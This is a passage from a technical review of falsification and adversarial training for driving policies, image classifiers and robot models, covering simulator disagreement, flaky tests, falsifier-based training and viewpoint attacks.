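| Lane change on a highway (FrenetiX) | 6 in 273 | 16 in 70 | 44 in 118 |

The search in the simple simulator completed the most runs and found the fewest confirmed failures. It may have produced many false alarms, missed real failures, or done both. The table does not show which, because it leaves out the failures that the detailed simulator rejected. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues checked separately for missed failures by taking a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and rerunning them in the detailed one, where 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the highway scenarios failed. MultiSim would have discarded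 all of those failures if it had used these two simulators.

Most of SimFusion's gain over the detailed simulator alone came from using two simulators rather than from the classifier that chose between them. SimFusion found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that chose between the simulators at random.

### The same scenario with a different result

A simulated test may also pass on one run and fail on another when nothing has changed. Engineers call such a test *flaky*. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran random driving scenarios ten times each in five test set-ups. The share of flaky tests varied with the set-up and the requirement, and reached 74% for keeping a safe distance from other cars in the BeamNG simulator.

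Newer results also vary widely between simulators. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeated 220 standard scenarios ten times each in CARLA. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number or type of violations changed between runs. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, this happened in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, though those runs used a different driving system and easier traffic. In 217 of the CARLA scenarios, runs began to diverge within the first three sensor readings, so the main cause was probably the way CARLA sets up a scene.

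Flakiness is a particular problem in collisions, where falsifiers spend much of their time. Osikowicz and colleagues found that collisions with other vehicles were among the least repeatable violations in CARLA. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) also reports that both collisions and a heavy load on the computer made CARLA's results vary more between runs.

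Flakiness makes a search look more successful than it is. If a scenario fails in 5% of its runs, the chance that it fails at least once in ten is 40%. A falsifier that tries many close variants of a promising scenario and keeps the worst result has almost the same effect as rerunning the scenario. In one of Amini and colleagues' set-ups, Pylot, an open-source driving system, violated the distance requirement in 19 of 1,000 random tests when each ran once, and in 66 when each ran ten times and the worst run counted. Nearly all of these failures must have been flaky, since 64 tests passed in some runs and failed in others.

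Amini and colleagues report a much larger effect for CARLA's built-in autopilot. They found 645 failures when they kept the worst of ten runs of each test, and none when they ran each test once. These figures are hard to reconcile with their count of 66 flaky tests in 1,000. If 645 tests failed at least once and only 66 were flaky, at least 579 would have failed every time, and single runs would have found them too.

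A flaky failure can still be real. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets disappeared from under the car. In most of the others, the car's behaviour varied slightly between runs but was plausible. Results also vary on a real track, where the closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs of the scenario labelled "Marginal 2" above. Rerunning a counterexample several times and reporting how often it fails is therefore more informative than accepting it after one failure or discarding it as flaky.

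### Does a harder search find more false alarms?

The robustness value in a simulator is the real one plus an error:

$$\rho_{\text{sim}}(\theta) = \rho_{\text{real}}(\theta) + e(\theta)$$

A falsifier can lower ρ_sim by finding a dangerous scenario or one where the simulator is badly wrong, and it cannot distinguish between them. A more intensive search may therefore return a larger share of false alarms, depending on the kind of errors the simulator makes.

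Suppose first that simulator errors are rare but large. For example, suppose 2% of simulated crossings are real failures with ρ between −1 and 0, and in one crossing in 10,000 a bug puts the pedestrian inside the car, which gives ρ = −2.5. Of the failures found by random sampling, 99.5% are real. A search that stops at its first failure is also unlikely to return the bug, but one that continues to minimize ρ will eventually return it as a false alarm.

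Suppose instead that the errors are common but moderate. The real margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4 metres and a standard deviation of 2, and the simulator's errors are independent and normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the simulated margin is −1, the real margin is 0 on average, so only half of such counterexamples are real. At a simulated margin of −2.25, the real margin averages −1 and about 87% are real, so a harder search produces more reliable counterexamples in this case.

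There is evidence that simulators make errors of the first kind. In BeamNG, the car often moved into the left lane just before the end of the road, which did not happen in the other two simulators. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco suspect that the road's abrupt end caused this. A search in BeamNG alone could exploit the error by producing road endings that trigger it. Developers of learned simulators already guard against similar problems. In *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), a neural network controls the surrounding traffic to make a driving system fail. Before each move, a check rejects sudden jumps and overlapping vehicles, because a failure caused by these would be an artifact of the simulator.

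Other evidence fits errors of the second kind. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco's classifier predicted disagreements mainly for roads on the boundary between passing and failing, where a small error can change the result. If large, isolated errors were the main problem, there should also be many disagreements among the worst failures. MultiSim favors roads with similar results in both simulators, which may have kept some of these disagreements out of the data, but the classifier's training data also included searches that deliberately looked for disagreements.

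Engineers at the robot maker ANYbotics also had few complaints about false alarms. In a small survey reported in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), they said that the failures found by a search tool called Surrealist matched those they had seen on real robots. Half were not concerned about the gap between simulation and reality, and the other half were only marginally concerned. The survey recorded the engineers' impressions and did not count how many simulated failures recurred on a robot.

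The track study cannot show whether long searches exploit the simulator's errors, because Fremont and colleagues sampled their scenarios at random. A direct test would be to collect failures from random sampling and from searches of increasing length in the same simulator, then repeat both sets on the track. If long searches do exploit the simulator's errors, their failures should recur on the track less often than the random ones.

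## A braking policy trained against a falsifier

In the retraining experiments described so far, each round of training ended before the next search for failures began. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, put a falsifier inside the training loop as the inner solver. The falsifier controls a car, and the system under test is a small neural network that drives the car behind it in the same lane.

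### Braking, cruise control and a safe start

The simulated road is a single straight lane 600 metres long. Twenty-five times a second, the network receives its car's speed, the gap to the car ahead, the difference in their speeds and both cars' accelerations, and outputs an acceleration. A run lasts up to 20 seconds.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train networks for two tasks, a braking assistant and adaptive cruise control. The braking assistant gets a reward of −1 if it hits the car ahead or reverses, and 0 otherwise. The cruise control gets the same penalty, plus smaller ones for following too closely and for driving slower than the car ahead. In both tasks, the specification is that the car never collides or reverses. Without the ban on reversing, a network could avoid some collisions by backing away.

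The car ahead starts at least a safe distance in front, because some collisions would be unavoidable if the cars started too close together. Wang and colleagues calculate this distance as Dynasto does, but with harder braking (10 metres per second squared), a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and no extra 5-metre margin. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is 7.5 metres. If the car in front then brakes as hard as it can, the follower can still avoid it by braking equally hard within 0.3 seconds.

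### The training loop

Training alternates between searching and learning:

1. Train the network for 200,000 steps without an adversary, so that it learns the basics. The car ahead follows accelerations recorded in real traffic. Wang and colleagues found that learning was slower if the adversary interfered too early.
2. Treat the network and the simulator as a black box. S-TaLiRo, using the cross-entropy method, searches for a starting position, a starting speed and a series of accelerations for the car ahead that violate the specification. It supplies 10 such traces.
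3. Train for 10 more iterations, with the simulator picking from these traces at random.
4. Run S-TaLiRo again on the updated network, and repeat.

These traces become out of date over 10 iterations, unlike the attacks in standard adversarial training. The falsifier and the network also optimize different quantities, since the falsifier lowers the robustness value while the network raises its reward.

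Wang and colleagues compared this method with *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. In that method, the adversary is a second neural network, which in this comparison drives the car ahead. Its reward is the negative of the first network's reward. Training alternates between 10 iterations for the first network and one for the adversary.

### Collisions in recorded and random traffic

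Wang and colleagues trained 10 networks with each method and tested them on 28,037 scenarios based on recorded traffic and, it appears, the same number with random accelerations. The table gives the average share of runs that ended in a collision:

| Trained with | Braking, recorded | Braking, random | Cruise control, recorded | Cruise control, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 4.59% | 6.05% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
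| Learned adversary | 2.70% | 3.59% | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| Falsifier | 0.015% | 0.025% | 0 | 0 |

In recorded traffic, a braking network had about 1,290 collisions when trained without an adversary, about 760 when trained with a learned adversary, and about 4 when trained with the falsifier. Networks trained without an adversary also reversed in 0.34% of recorded scenarios and 0.40% of random ones, while those trained with the falsifier reversed in no recorded scenarios and 0.0018% of random ones.

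Wang and colleagues explain that a learned adversary searches for situations in which the network's reward is low, and these need not be dangerous. This explanation is plausible for cruise control, where the adversary is also rewarded if the network drives too slowly. It does not fit the braking task, in which the network loses reward only by colliding or reversing.

A more likely explanation for the braking result is that the learned adversary gets too little information. Once collisions are rare, its reward is 0 in nearly every run, while the falsifier's robustness value still shows which runs came close to a collision. Rewarding the learned adversary with the negative of the robustness value would test this explanation.

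The falsifier may also have used more computation, because Wang and colleagues' algorithm counts only the network's training steps, not the simulations the falsifier runs to search for traces.

### A test without a falsifier

The recorded test scenarios are based on highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German highways. Wang and colleagues took 10 seconds of acceleration data from each recorded car and added the same 10 seconds in reverse order to fill a 20-second run. They kept the test recordings separate from the training data, so the results show that the networks generalize to unfamiliar traffic of the same kind. None of the test scenarios came from a new search for failures.

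Zero collisions in 28,037 scenarios show with 95% confidence that the collision rate in such traffic is below about 0.011%, but they are weak evidence about the worst case. In the transmission benchmark, 15,000 random runs missed a violation that several guided searches found.

Random accelerations may also be easier to handle than they sound. Suppose the simulator draws a new value between −10 and 10 metres per second squared at every step. Braking and accelerating then largely cancel out, so the chance that the car ahead averages even 5 metres per second squared of braking over a given second is below 1 in 100,000. A full emergency stop, which the safe distance was designed for, would almost never occur.

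Wang and colleagues left out falsified scenarios because a network is bound to get a low reward in them. But that is only certain for counterexamples already found for that network, and a new search may not find any. The starting distance is meant to make every scenario solvable, so a falsifier would find no counterexamples for a good enough network. A fairer test would run the same search, with the same simulation budget, on all the finished networks and count how many fail. Repeating the test with a falsifier that uses a different algorithm would show whether the networks had merely adapted to the way S-TaLiRo searches.

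Another weakness of the braking results is that the network could receive a perfect score by stopping at once and staying there. Wang and colleagues do not report speeds, so some of the improvement may come from excessive caution. This is less of a concern for the cruise-control networks, which lose 0.05 per step if they stand still while the car ahead drives away. In less than a second, that adds up to more than the penalty for a collision.

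### Attacks on recorded city traffic

*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies closed-loop adversarial training to more complicated traffic. It replays 500 scenes from recordings released by the self-driving company Waymo in the MetaDrive simulator, using 400 of them for training. In each scene, one other vehicle becomes the attacker, and a motion-prediction network generates 32 plausible paths for it. CAT compares these paths with the ego vehicle's last five runs in the same scene and picks the one with the best combination of likelihood and collision risk.

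This inner solver resembles random sampling that keeps the worst of k tries, but it also favours likely paths, as adaptive stress testing does. It takes about 3 seconds per scene. STRIVE, an earlier method, takes about two and a half minutes, too slow for a search that training repeats thousands of times.

Zhang and colleagues did attack their finished policies afresh, using 100 scenes that they had kept out of training:

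| Trained with | Route completed, ordinary traffic | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Crashes, fresh CAT attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 72.9% | 19.9% | 43.3% |
| Hand-written attack rules | 62.4% | 15.6% | 30.3% |
| CAT attacks prepared before training | 68.9% | 17.2% | 37.0% |
| CAT attacks on the current policy | 72.5% | 13.4% | 28.2% |

Updating the attacks during training, rather than preparing them in advance, lowered the crash rate under attack by about 9 percentage points, but the best policy still crashed in more than a quarter of the attacked scenes. Some of these crashes may have been unavoidable, because CAT has no equivalent of the safe starting distance.

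*VCAT* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2024) trains the attacker and the car in separate stages. In the first, the car's policy stays fixed while the attacker learns to make the car crash, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. At a junction without traffic lights, the bonus raised the crash rate under attack from 22.2% to 83.4%. The car then learns to defend itself against the fixed attacker.

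The evidence for the defence is much weaker. In random traffic, the car had crashed in only 1% to 2% of runs before this training, which left almost no room for improvement. Afterwards, it crashed in 1% to 3% of runs, depending on the junction. Against a different learned attacker, the trained car crashed in 3% to 11% of runs, but Cai and colleagues give no figure for another car facing that attacker. They also did not train a new VCAT attacker against the trained car, which would have shown whether the car had learned to handle dangerous traffic in general or only one opponent.

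### The training attack as the test

A fresh attack can still give a flattering result if the same method supplied the training attacks. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, tested four policies against three kinds of attack. Their own method, SAGE, uses two versions of a motion-prediction network, one tuned for dangerous driving and one for realistic driving. Averaging the weights of the two gives attacks of intermediate strength, so the attacks can become gradually harder and more frequent as training proceeds. The table shows how often each policy crashed:

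| Trained with | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| SAGE | 31% | 31% | 33% |
| CAT | 37% | 30% | 39% |
| Hand-written attack rules | 33% | 35% | 29% |

Each adversarially trained policy had the lowest crash rate of the four against the attacks it trained on, although the SAGE-trained policy nearly matched the CAT-trained one against CAT's attacks. The CAT-trained policy's crash rate rose from 30% to 39% when the attacks came from hand-written rules. That is still lower than the 46% for the policy trained only on recorded traffic, so part of the benefit carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

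The choice of test scenes therefore matters when judging such methods. *Adv-BMT* (2025), for example, reports tests on 100 recorded scenes and 100 collision scenes from its own generator. The scoring method matters too. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) trained two driving systems on generated near-collisions paired with examples of how to avoid them. One, UniAD, became much better at predicting the right path but only modestly safer in closed-loop driving.

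### The cost in ordinary driving

A car can avoid many attacks by driving slowly. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, the policy trained on hand-written attacks had the lowest crash rate in ordinary traffic, at 13%. It also averaged only 6.0 metres per second and completed 63% of its route, compared with 9.0 metres per second and 72% for the policy trained on recorded traffic.

Whether CAT has the same drawback is unclear. Three studies trained policies with and without it, using the same simulator, recordings from the same dataset and the same learning algorithm. The third is Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*. In ordinary traffic they found:

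| Study | Route completed, without CAT → with CAT | Crashes, without CAT → with CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 72.9% → 72.5% | 19.9% → 13.4% |
| Nie and colleagues | 72% → 67% | 23% → 18% |
| Mei and colleagues | 73.7% → 75.7% | 18.7% → 16.0% |

All three studies found fewer crashes with CAT, and Nie and colleagues also found that it reduced the average speed by about 20%. Their results for route completion differ. The two later studies share several authors, yet one found a loss and the other a gain. Differences of a few points may come from the choice of scenes or chance variation between training runs.

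Mei and colleagues attribute excessive caution partly to attacks in which no driver could avoid a crash. If every action ends in a crash, the policy can't learn from the penalty which action is best, but it can learn to avoid traffic altogether. They tuned the attack generator toward scenarios that a rule-based expert driver could handle, which reduced the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20 out of about 15,000. The expert has access to every other vehicle's future path but responds to threats only by braking or accelerating, so some scenarios classed as unsolvable may have been solvable by swerving.

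With the solvable attacks, the crash rate in ordinary traffic fell from 16.0% to 14.8%, which is within the variation between training runs, and route completion rose from 75.7% to 77.8%. Choosing scenarios according to the policy's current weaknesses helped more. A second network predicts the probability p that the policy will succeed in a scenario, and training picks the scenario with a weight of 1 − p. A scenario with a 40% chance of success therefore comes up six times as often as one with a 90% chance. With this addition, the crash rate fell to 11.8% in ordinary traffic and 31.4% under attack, compared with 16.0% and 35.8% for CAT.

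The full method also needed 41% fewer training steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16%. The step count excludes the simulations used to train the predictor, a kind of surrogate model.

### Old failures that return

A policy that learns to survive new attacks may no longer handle earlier ones. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test track, calls a related difficulty the "seesaw problem". *Self-driving cars* (University of Michigan Engineering, 2026) reports his finding that after a system is trained on one failure, another version of it or an entirely new failure often appears.

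His team's remedy is to train on near misses as well as crashes. Near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulation, and each one contains a manoeuvre that worked. A falsifier that supplies only counterexamples discards these runs, even though their small positive robustness values make them easy to identify. University of Michigan Engineering reports a 90% improvement in safety performance on the test track but does not define the measure.

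The way a training loop stores its attacks also affects forgetting. In the braking experiment, S-TaLiRo's traces targeted the current network, so nothing ensured that an old failure would come up again. Mei and colleagues keep up to five attacks for each recorded scene and delete the oldest to make room for a new one. While an attack remains in the pool, their weighting makes it more likely to be selected as the policy's predicted chance of surviving it falls. A fall from 95% to 40% makes it 12 times as likely. Once an attack is deleted, it can return only if the generator produces it again.

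Nie and colleagues say that SAGE reduces forgetting, but their evidence is that the policy still drives well in ordinary traffic. To measure whether it also still avoids earlier failures, they would have to save the attacks from every stage of training and run the finished policy on all of them.

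## Image classifiers trained against their worst camera viewpoints

An image classifier is easier to attack than a driving policy because the label it gives one image has no effect on the next image. The tester also knows the correct label before the search begins, so a wrong label is clearly the classifier's error. Finding the worst image can still be hard, even when the adversary chooses only three numbers.

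### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues compared their three inner solvers on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of rotated and shifted images that ordinary classifiers still labelled correctly:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 combinations | 2.8% | 31.4% |

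Gradient ascent lowered accuracy less than ten random guesses did, even with full access to the classifier. Yang and colleagues later tried a finer grid of 7,500 combinations, which lowered accuracy only slightly further, so the coarse grid probably comes close to the true worst case.

Engstrom and colleagues then trained classifiers on altered images and attacked them with the same grid:

| Trained on | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, grid |
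|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| One random draw per image | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 draws per image | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, training with random rotations and shifts produced most of the improvement in accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, it produced almost none and lowered ordinary accuracy by 10 points, while training on the worst of ten random draws raised accuracy under attack by 21 points without a similar drop in ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that using more than ten draws helped very little.

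A classifier can also label several randomly altered copies of an image and return the most common label. With this vote added to worst-of-ten training, accuracy under the grid attack reached 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Adversarial training on small pixel changes did not help much, as a CIFAR-10 classifier trained that way got only 6% of images right under the same attack.

### A camera with six settings

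*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced *viewpoint-invariant adversarial training* (VIAT), in which the adversary moves the camera. This gives the classifier views that rotating a photograph can't produce, such as a chair from behind. Each viewpoint is described by three angles and three shifts in position. The first angle varies by up to 180 degrees either way around the object, the second by up to 30 degrees either way, and the third from 20 to 160 degrees. The camera can also shift by up to 0.5, 1 and 0.5 units along the three axes, from a starting point 4 units from the centre.

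VIAT produces the images with a *neural radiance field* (NeRF), a neural network that learns the shape and appearance of one object from pictures taken at many angles. For any point in space and any viewing direction, the network outputs a colour c and a density τ. To compute a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and adds up the colours at points along it:

$$
C = \sum_m T_m\, \alpha_m\, c_m, \qquad \alpha_m = 1 - e^{-\tau_m \delta_m}, \qquad T_m = e^{-\sum_{j<m} \tau_j \delta_j}
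$$

Here δ is the distance to the next point, α is the share of light that a point blocks, and T is the share that gets past everything in front of it. If a ray crosses thin haze with τδ = 0.1 and then meets a solid surface, the haze supplies about 10% of the pixel's colour and the surface about 90%. Training adjusts the network until its pixels match those of the original pictures. Ruan and colleagues used Instant-NGP, a much faster version of the method.

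In falsification terms, the NeRF is the simulator, the six camera settings are the scenario parameters, the classifier's loss replaces −ρ, and a run is a single image. Ruan and colleagues built ten synthetic objects for each of 100 ImageNet categories and kept one per category for testing.

### A distribution instead of a single worst viewpoint

The usual inner solver returns one perturbation per image. VIAT's inner solver returns a probability distribution p over viewpoints for each object i:

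$$
\min_{w} \sum_i \max_{p_i} \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_i}\, L\big(w, R_i(v), y_i\big) + \lambda H(p_i) \Big]
$$

R(v) is the image from viewpoint v, and y is the object's label. H is the entropy of the distribution p, which increases as p spreads out, and λ is a small weight (0.01). Without the entropy term, the best p would put all its probability on the single worst viewpoint.

Ruan and colleagues want a distribution of viewpoints because a classifier trained on a narrow set of bad ones may learn only those. They also say that a distribution reduces the effect of differences between the NeRF and the real object, presumably because a rendering flaw that fools the classifier from one exact position matters less in an average over many positions.

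When they plotted the loss of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, against two of the camera angles, they found several separate regions of high loss. ViewFool, an earlier attack, searched with one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which can cover only one such region well. Their own inner solver, GMVFool, uses a weighted mixture of 15 bells:

1. Pick a bell at random according to the weights and draw a viewpoint from it. Do this 100 times. A squashing function keeps every draw within the allowed ranges.
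2. Render an image from each viewpoint and compute the classifier's loss.
3. From these losses, estimate how to change each bell's centre, width and weight to raise the average loss. Add the gradient of the entropy term, which has an exact formula.
4. Make the change, rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, and return to step 1.

The estimate in step 3 uses *natural evolution strategies*. For a single bell with centre μ and width σ, each draw is μ + σr, where r is a standard normal random number. The estimated direction for the centre is the average of the loss times r over the draws. If a draw with r = 1 has a loss of 3 and one with r = −1 has a loss of 1, the average is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the centre moves towards the first draw.

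The method needs only the loss values, so the renderer and the classifier can both be black boxes. A NeRF is differentiable, but computing its gradients for a whole image takes too much memory. The average loss over a bell-shaped distribution of viewpoints also changes smoothly as the distribution moves, even where the loss itself jumps.

The guided search was most useful against classifiers that random search seldom fooled. Random search succeeded against ResNet-50 64% of the time, while GMVFool with five bells succeeded 92% of the time. Against Swin-B, a more robust classifier, the rates were 20% and 70%. On ResNet-50, going from one bell to five made the viewpoints more varied, raising the entropy from −10.2 to −0.7, and lowered the success rate by less than a percentage point.

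### Reusing earlier searches

A full search takes 50 rounds of 100 images, or 5,000 renderings per object. Searching all 900 training objects once takes 4.5 million renderings, and repeating the search in each of the 60 epochs (passes through the training data) would take 270 million.

VIAT runs the full search only in the first epoch. After that, it updates one randomly chosen object per category in each epoch, starting from that object's existing distribution and running 10 rounds instead of 50. The remaining 59 epochs together need 5.9 million renderings, which brings the total to about 4% of the original figure.

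Updating only some of the objects in each epoch leaves most of the distributions out of date. With nine training objects per category, each distribution is updated about every nine epochs, while the classifier keeps changing. Ruan and colleagues argue that a wide distribution stays useful for longer than a single viewpoint would. This is plausible, but training a second classifier with updates for every object in every epoch would show how much accuracy the shortcut loses.

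VIAT also shares viewpoint distributions between objects in the same category to prevent overfitting, because the distributions become narrower late in training. For a training image of a sofa, half the time it draws the viewpoint from a different sofa's distribution. This works because objects in the same category tend to be hard to recognize from similar angles. Accuracy improved with moderate sharing and fell with too much.

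*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), an extended version of the paper, reports that GMVFool takes 3 minutes per object on one GPU, while ViewFool takes 8 hours. Most of that difference probably comes from the faster renderer, since ViewFool's search is much like GMVFool's with a single Gaussian. VIAT still requires a lot of computation. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training ResNet-50 with it on 1,000 objects takes around 400 GPU hours.

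### Accuracy on rendered objects

Ruan and colleagues compared VIAT with ways of adding rendered images to the training set that take less computation. The table shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures and under each attack. ViT-B/16 is a transformer-based classifier.

| Added to the training images | ResNet-50: ordinary | ViewFool | GMVFool | ViT-B/16: ordinary | ViewFool | GMVFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
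| Nothing | 85.6% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Usual viewpoints | 85.8% | 16.5% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 43.3% | 46.5% |
| Random viewpoints | 85.8% | 34.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.0% | 67.3% |
| VIAT with ViewFool | 85.7% | 55.1% | 58.8% | 92.7% | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| VIAT with GMVFool | 85.7% | 59.8% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 82.8% | 83.1% |

Random viewpoints account for about half of VIAT's gain against GMVFool on ResNet-50 and about 70% of it on ViT-B/16. Most of the aircraft taxiing system's improvement also came from ordinary random scenes. But searching for bad cases added another 16 to 26 points for the image classifiers, far more than it did for the taxiing network.

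Even training on rendered images from the usual viewpoints raised accuracy against GMVFool by 10 to 17 points. Some of the original failures may therefore have come as much from unfamiliarity with rendered images as from unfamiliar angles.

VIAT barely changed accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training on pixel changes usually lowers it more, and in Engstrom and colleagues' tests it reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 80%. One likely reason for the difference is that VIAT trains on 32 ordinary images for every adversarial one.

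Using a mixture of bell curves contributed between 1 and 5 points. Ruan and colleagues attribute this gain to classifiers trained with ViewFool overfitting to that attack. Their figures don't fit this explanation well, because those classifiers did worse against ViewFool than against GMVFool. A better explanation may be that a single bell curve covers only one harmful region per object, so a new search finds another.

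They also released ImageNet-V+, a fixed set of 100,000 images from harmful viewpoints. VIAT raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on it from 11.8% to 75.5%, and ResNet-50's from 15.7% to 31.3%. These gains are hard to interpret because the images come from all 1,000 synthetic objects, including those that VIAT uses for training, and because GMVFool selected the viewpoints to fool an ordinary ViT-B/16, which partly explains that classifier's low starting score.

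An image may not show enough to justify its label, even when the label is known in advance. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), a study of nine vision models, describes "accidental" viewpoints, such as an angle that hides a painting's structure. VIAT's objective does not exclude these viewpoints. Errors from them are comparable to unavoidable crashes, and training should not be expected to fix them.

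### Real photographs and a small guarantee

On real images the gains were much smaller. Objectron is a collection of videos of everyday objects, and Ruan and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on five of its categories:

| | Shoe | Camera | Mug | Chair | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.3% | 81.4% | 97.7% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| VIAT | 76.7% | 86.9% | 99.1% | 39.8% | 63.4% |

The average gain on ordinary videos is 2.3 points, compared with about 50 on rendered images from adversarial viewpoints. People rarely film a chair from its worst angle, so one would expect a small gain on ordinary videos even if VIAT worked perfectly. One would also expect a small gain if the classifier had mainly learned to handle NeRF images. Telling these explanations apart would require photographs of real objects from the viewpoints that the search found.

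Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) later came close to this test in *AdvDreamer Unveils*. They started from a single photograph of an object, used generative models to picture it in different poses, and searched for harmful ones. They then placed 12 real objects in the harmful poses and filmed them. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, recognized all 12 objects in their natural positions, none in the generated pictures, and 51% of the 3,807 video frames. The poses therefore caused errors with real objects too, but about half as often as in the generated pictures.

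The search tended to drift towards distorted shapes, so a scoring network penalized unnatural images. The penalty raised OpenCLIP's accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 54.0%, which suggests that some of the failures found without it were caused by flaws in the generated images. A falsifier can find similar false alarms in a faulty simulator.

The extended VIAT paper adds a mathematical guarantee called ViewRS. It applies to a "smoothed" classifier, which averages a classifier's outputs over slightly different viewpoints. If one label leads this average by a large enough margin, the smoothed classifier provably returns that label for every viewpoint within a certain radius of the original. VIAT raised the average radius for ResNet-50 from 0.105 to 0.150. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to moving the camera about 18 degrees around the object with everything else fixed, so the guarantee covers a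 small part of the range that VIAT searches. It also holds only for images rendered by the NeRF, and each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong because it relies on 1,000 random samples.

### Vision-language models

Since VIAT, much of this research has moved to models that connect images with text. These were more robust than older classifiers but still much less accurate from adversarial viewpoints. In the extended VIAT paper, the largest version of OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 76% of ordinary views of the synthetic objects and 48% of the images in ImageNet-V+.

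Running VIAT on models of this size would take a great deal of computation, so Omniview-Tuning selects from stored views instead of searching for new ones. Its training set has about 4.6 million images of nearly 95,000 objects, with 100 views of each synthetic object and about 30 of each real one. Before each epoch, the method finds the five views of each object whose internal representations are furthest from that object's typical one. Training then moves their representations closer to the typical one, changing only a small set of added weights. The inner solver is thus a grid search over stored images, so it cannot find viewpoints missing from the collection.

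Average accuracy on four viewpoint benchmarks rose by 9 to 10 points for three sizes of OpenCLIP. The objects in one of these benchmarks, ImageNet-V+, also appear in the training set, but accuracy rose on the other three as well. Accuracy fell on unrelated tasks. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the middle-sized model's accuracy dropped from 77% to 69%.

The poses found by the AdvDreamer search also lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, although the search only had access to a version of CLIP. GPT-4o answered 75% of questions about the original pictures correctly, 56% after random changes of pose and 50% in the worst poses found. Random changes alone therefore caused 19 of the 25 points lost. The search made a much larger difference on OpenCLIP, which answered 63% correctly for random poses and 18% for the worst, perhaps because the search could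 query that model directly.

Later models still had trouble with changes of viewpoint. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well vision-language models can judge from pictures how far a task has progressed. Most did substantially worse when the pictures came from different viewpoints. Prompting the models to reason step by step only modestly improved strong ones such as GPT-5, and often reduced accuracy when the pictures came from a single viewpoint.

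### Robots bring back the closed loop

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements, so an error on one image affects the next. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) searched for conditions that make such models fail in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. They used CMA-ES, the optimizer that ForeSee uses on the transmission model, to vary the orientation of objects, the lighting, or the position of a printed picture on the table.

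A task either succeeds or fails, and that result alone gives the search little guidance. Liu and colleagues therefore score each run by how far the robot's movements depart from its usual ones, and add a large bonus if the task fails. The bonus is needed because a robot can move unusually and still complete the task. OpenVLA, an open-source model, failed 23.5% of tasks under normal conditions, 56% with objects in random orientations and 83% in the worst orientations the search found. The search allowed any orientation, including a cup on its side, so some of these tasks may have been harder for any robot. Liu and colleagues also report that training on the cases they found made the models more robust.

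Moving the camera can be just as damaging. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites an evaluation in which camera changes cut success rates from over 90% to below 30%. In *GS-VLA* (2026), a small displacement of the camera mount reduced success on LIBERO from about 90% to about 10% in the worst case.

Recent remedies rely on faster rendering more than on adversarial search. *Efficient Camera Pose Augmentation for View Generalization in Robotic Policy Learning* (2026) reconstructs a scene from a few pictures in a single pass and adds varied new views to the training data. *GS-VLA* uses a small network to redraw each image as it would look from the camera's original position, then passes it to the robot's model. This recovers much of the lost performance without retraining the model, but it assumes that the camera has moved only a short way, whereas VIAT trains for viewpoints all around the object.

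## How falsifiers and inner solvers differ, and what each can use from the other

A falsifier and an inner solver both search for the conditions in which a system does worst, but under very different constraints. The table compares four of the searches described so far.

| | Transmission benchmark | Braking policy in training | Pixel changes on CIFAR-10 | VIAT's camera viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
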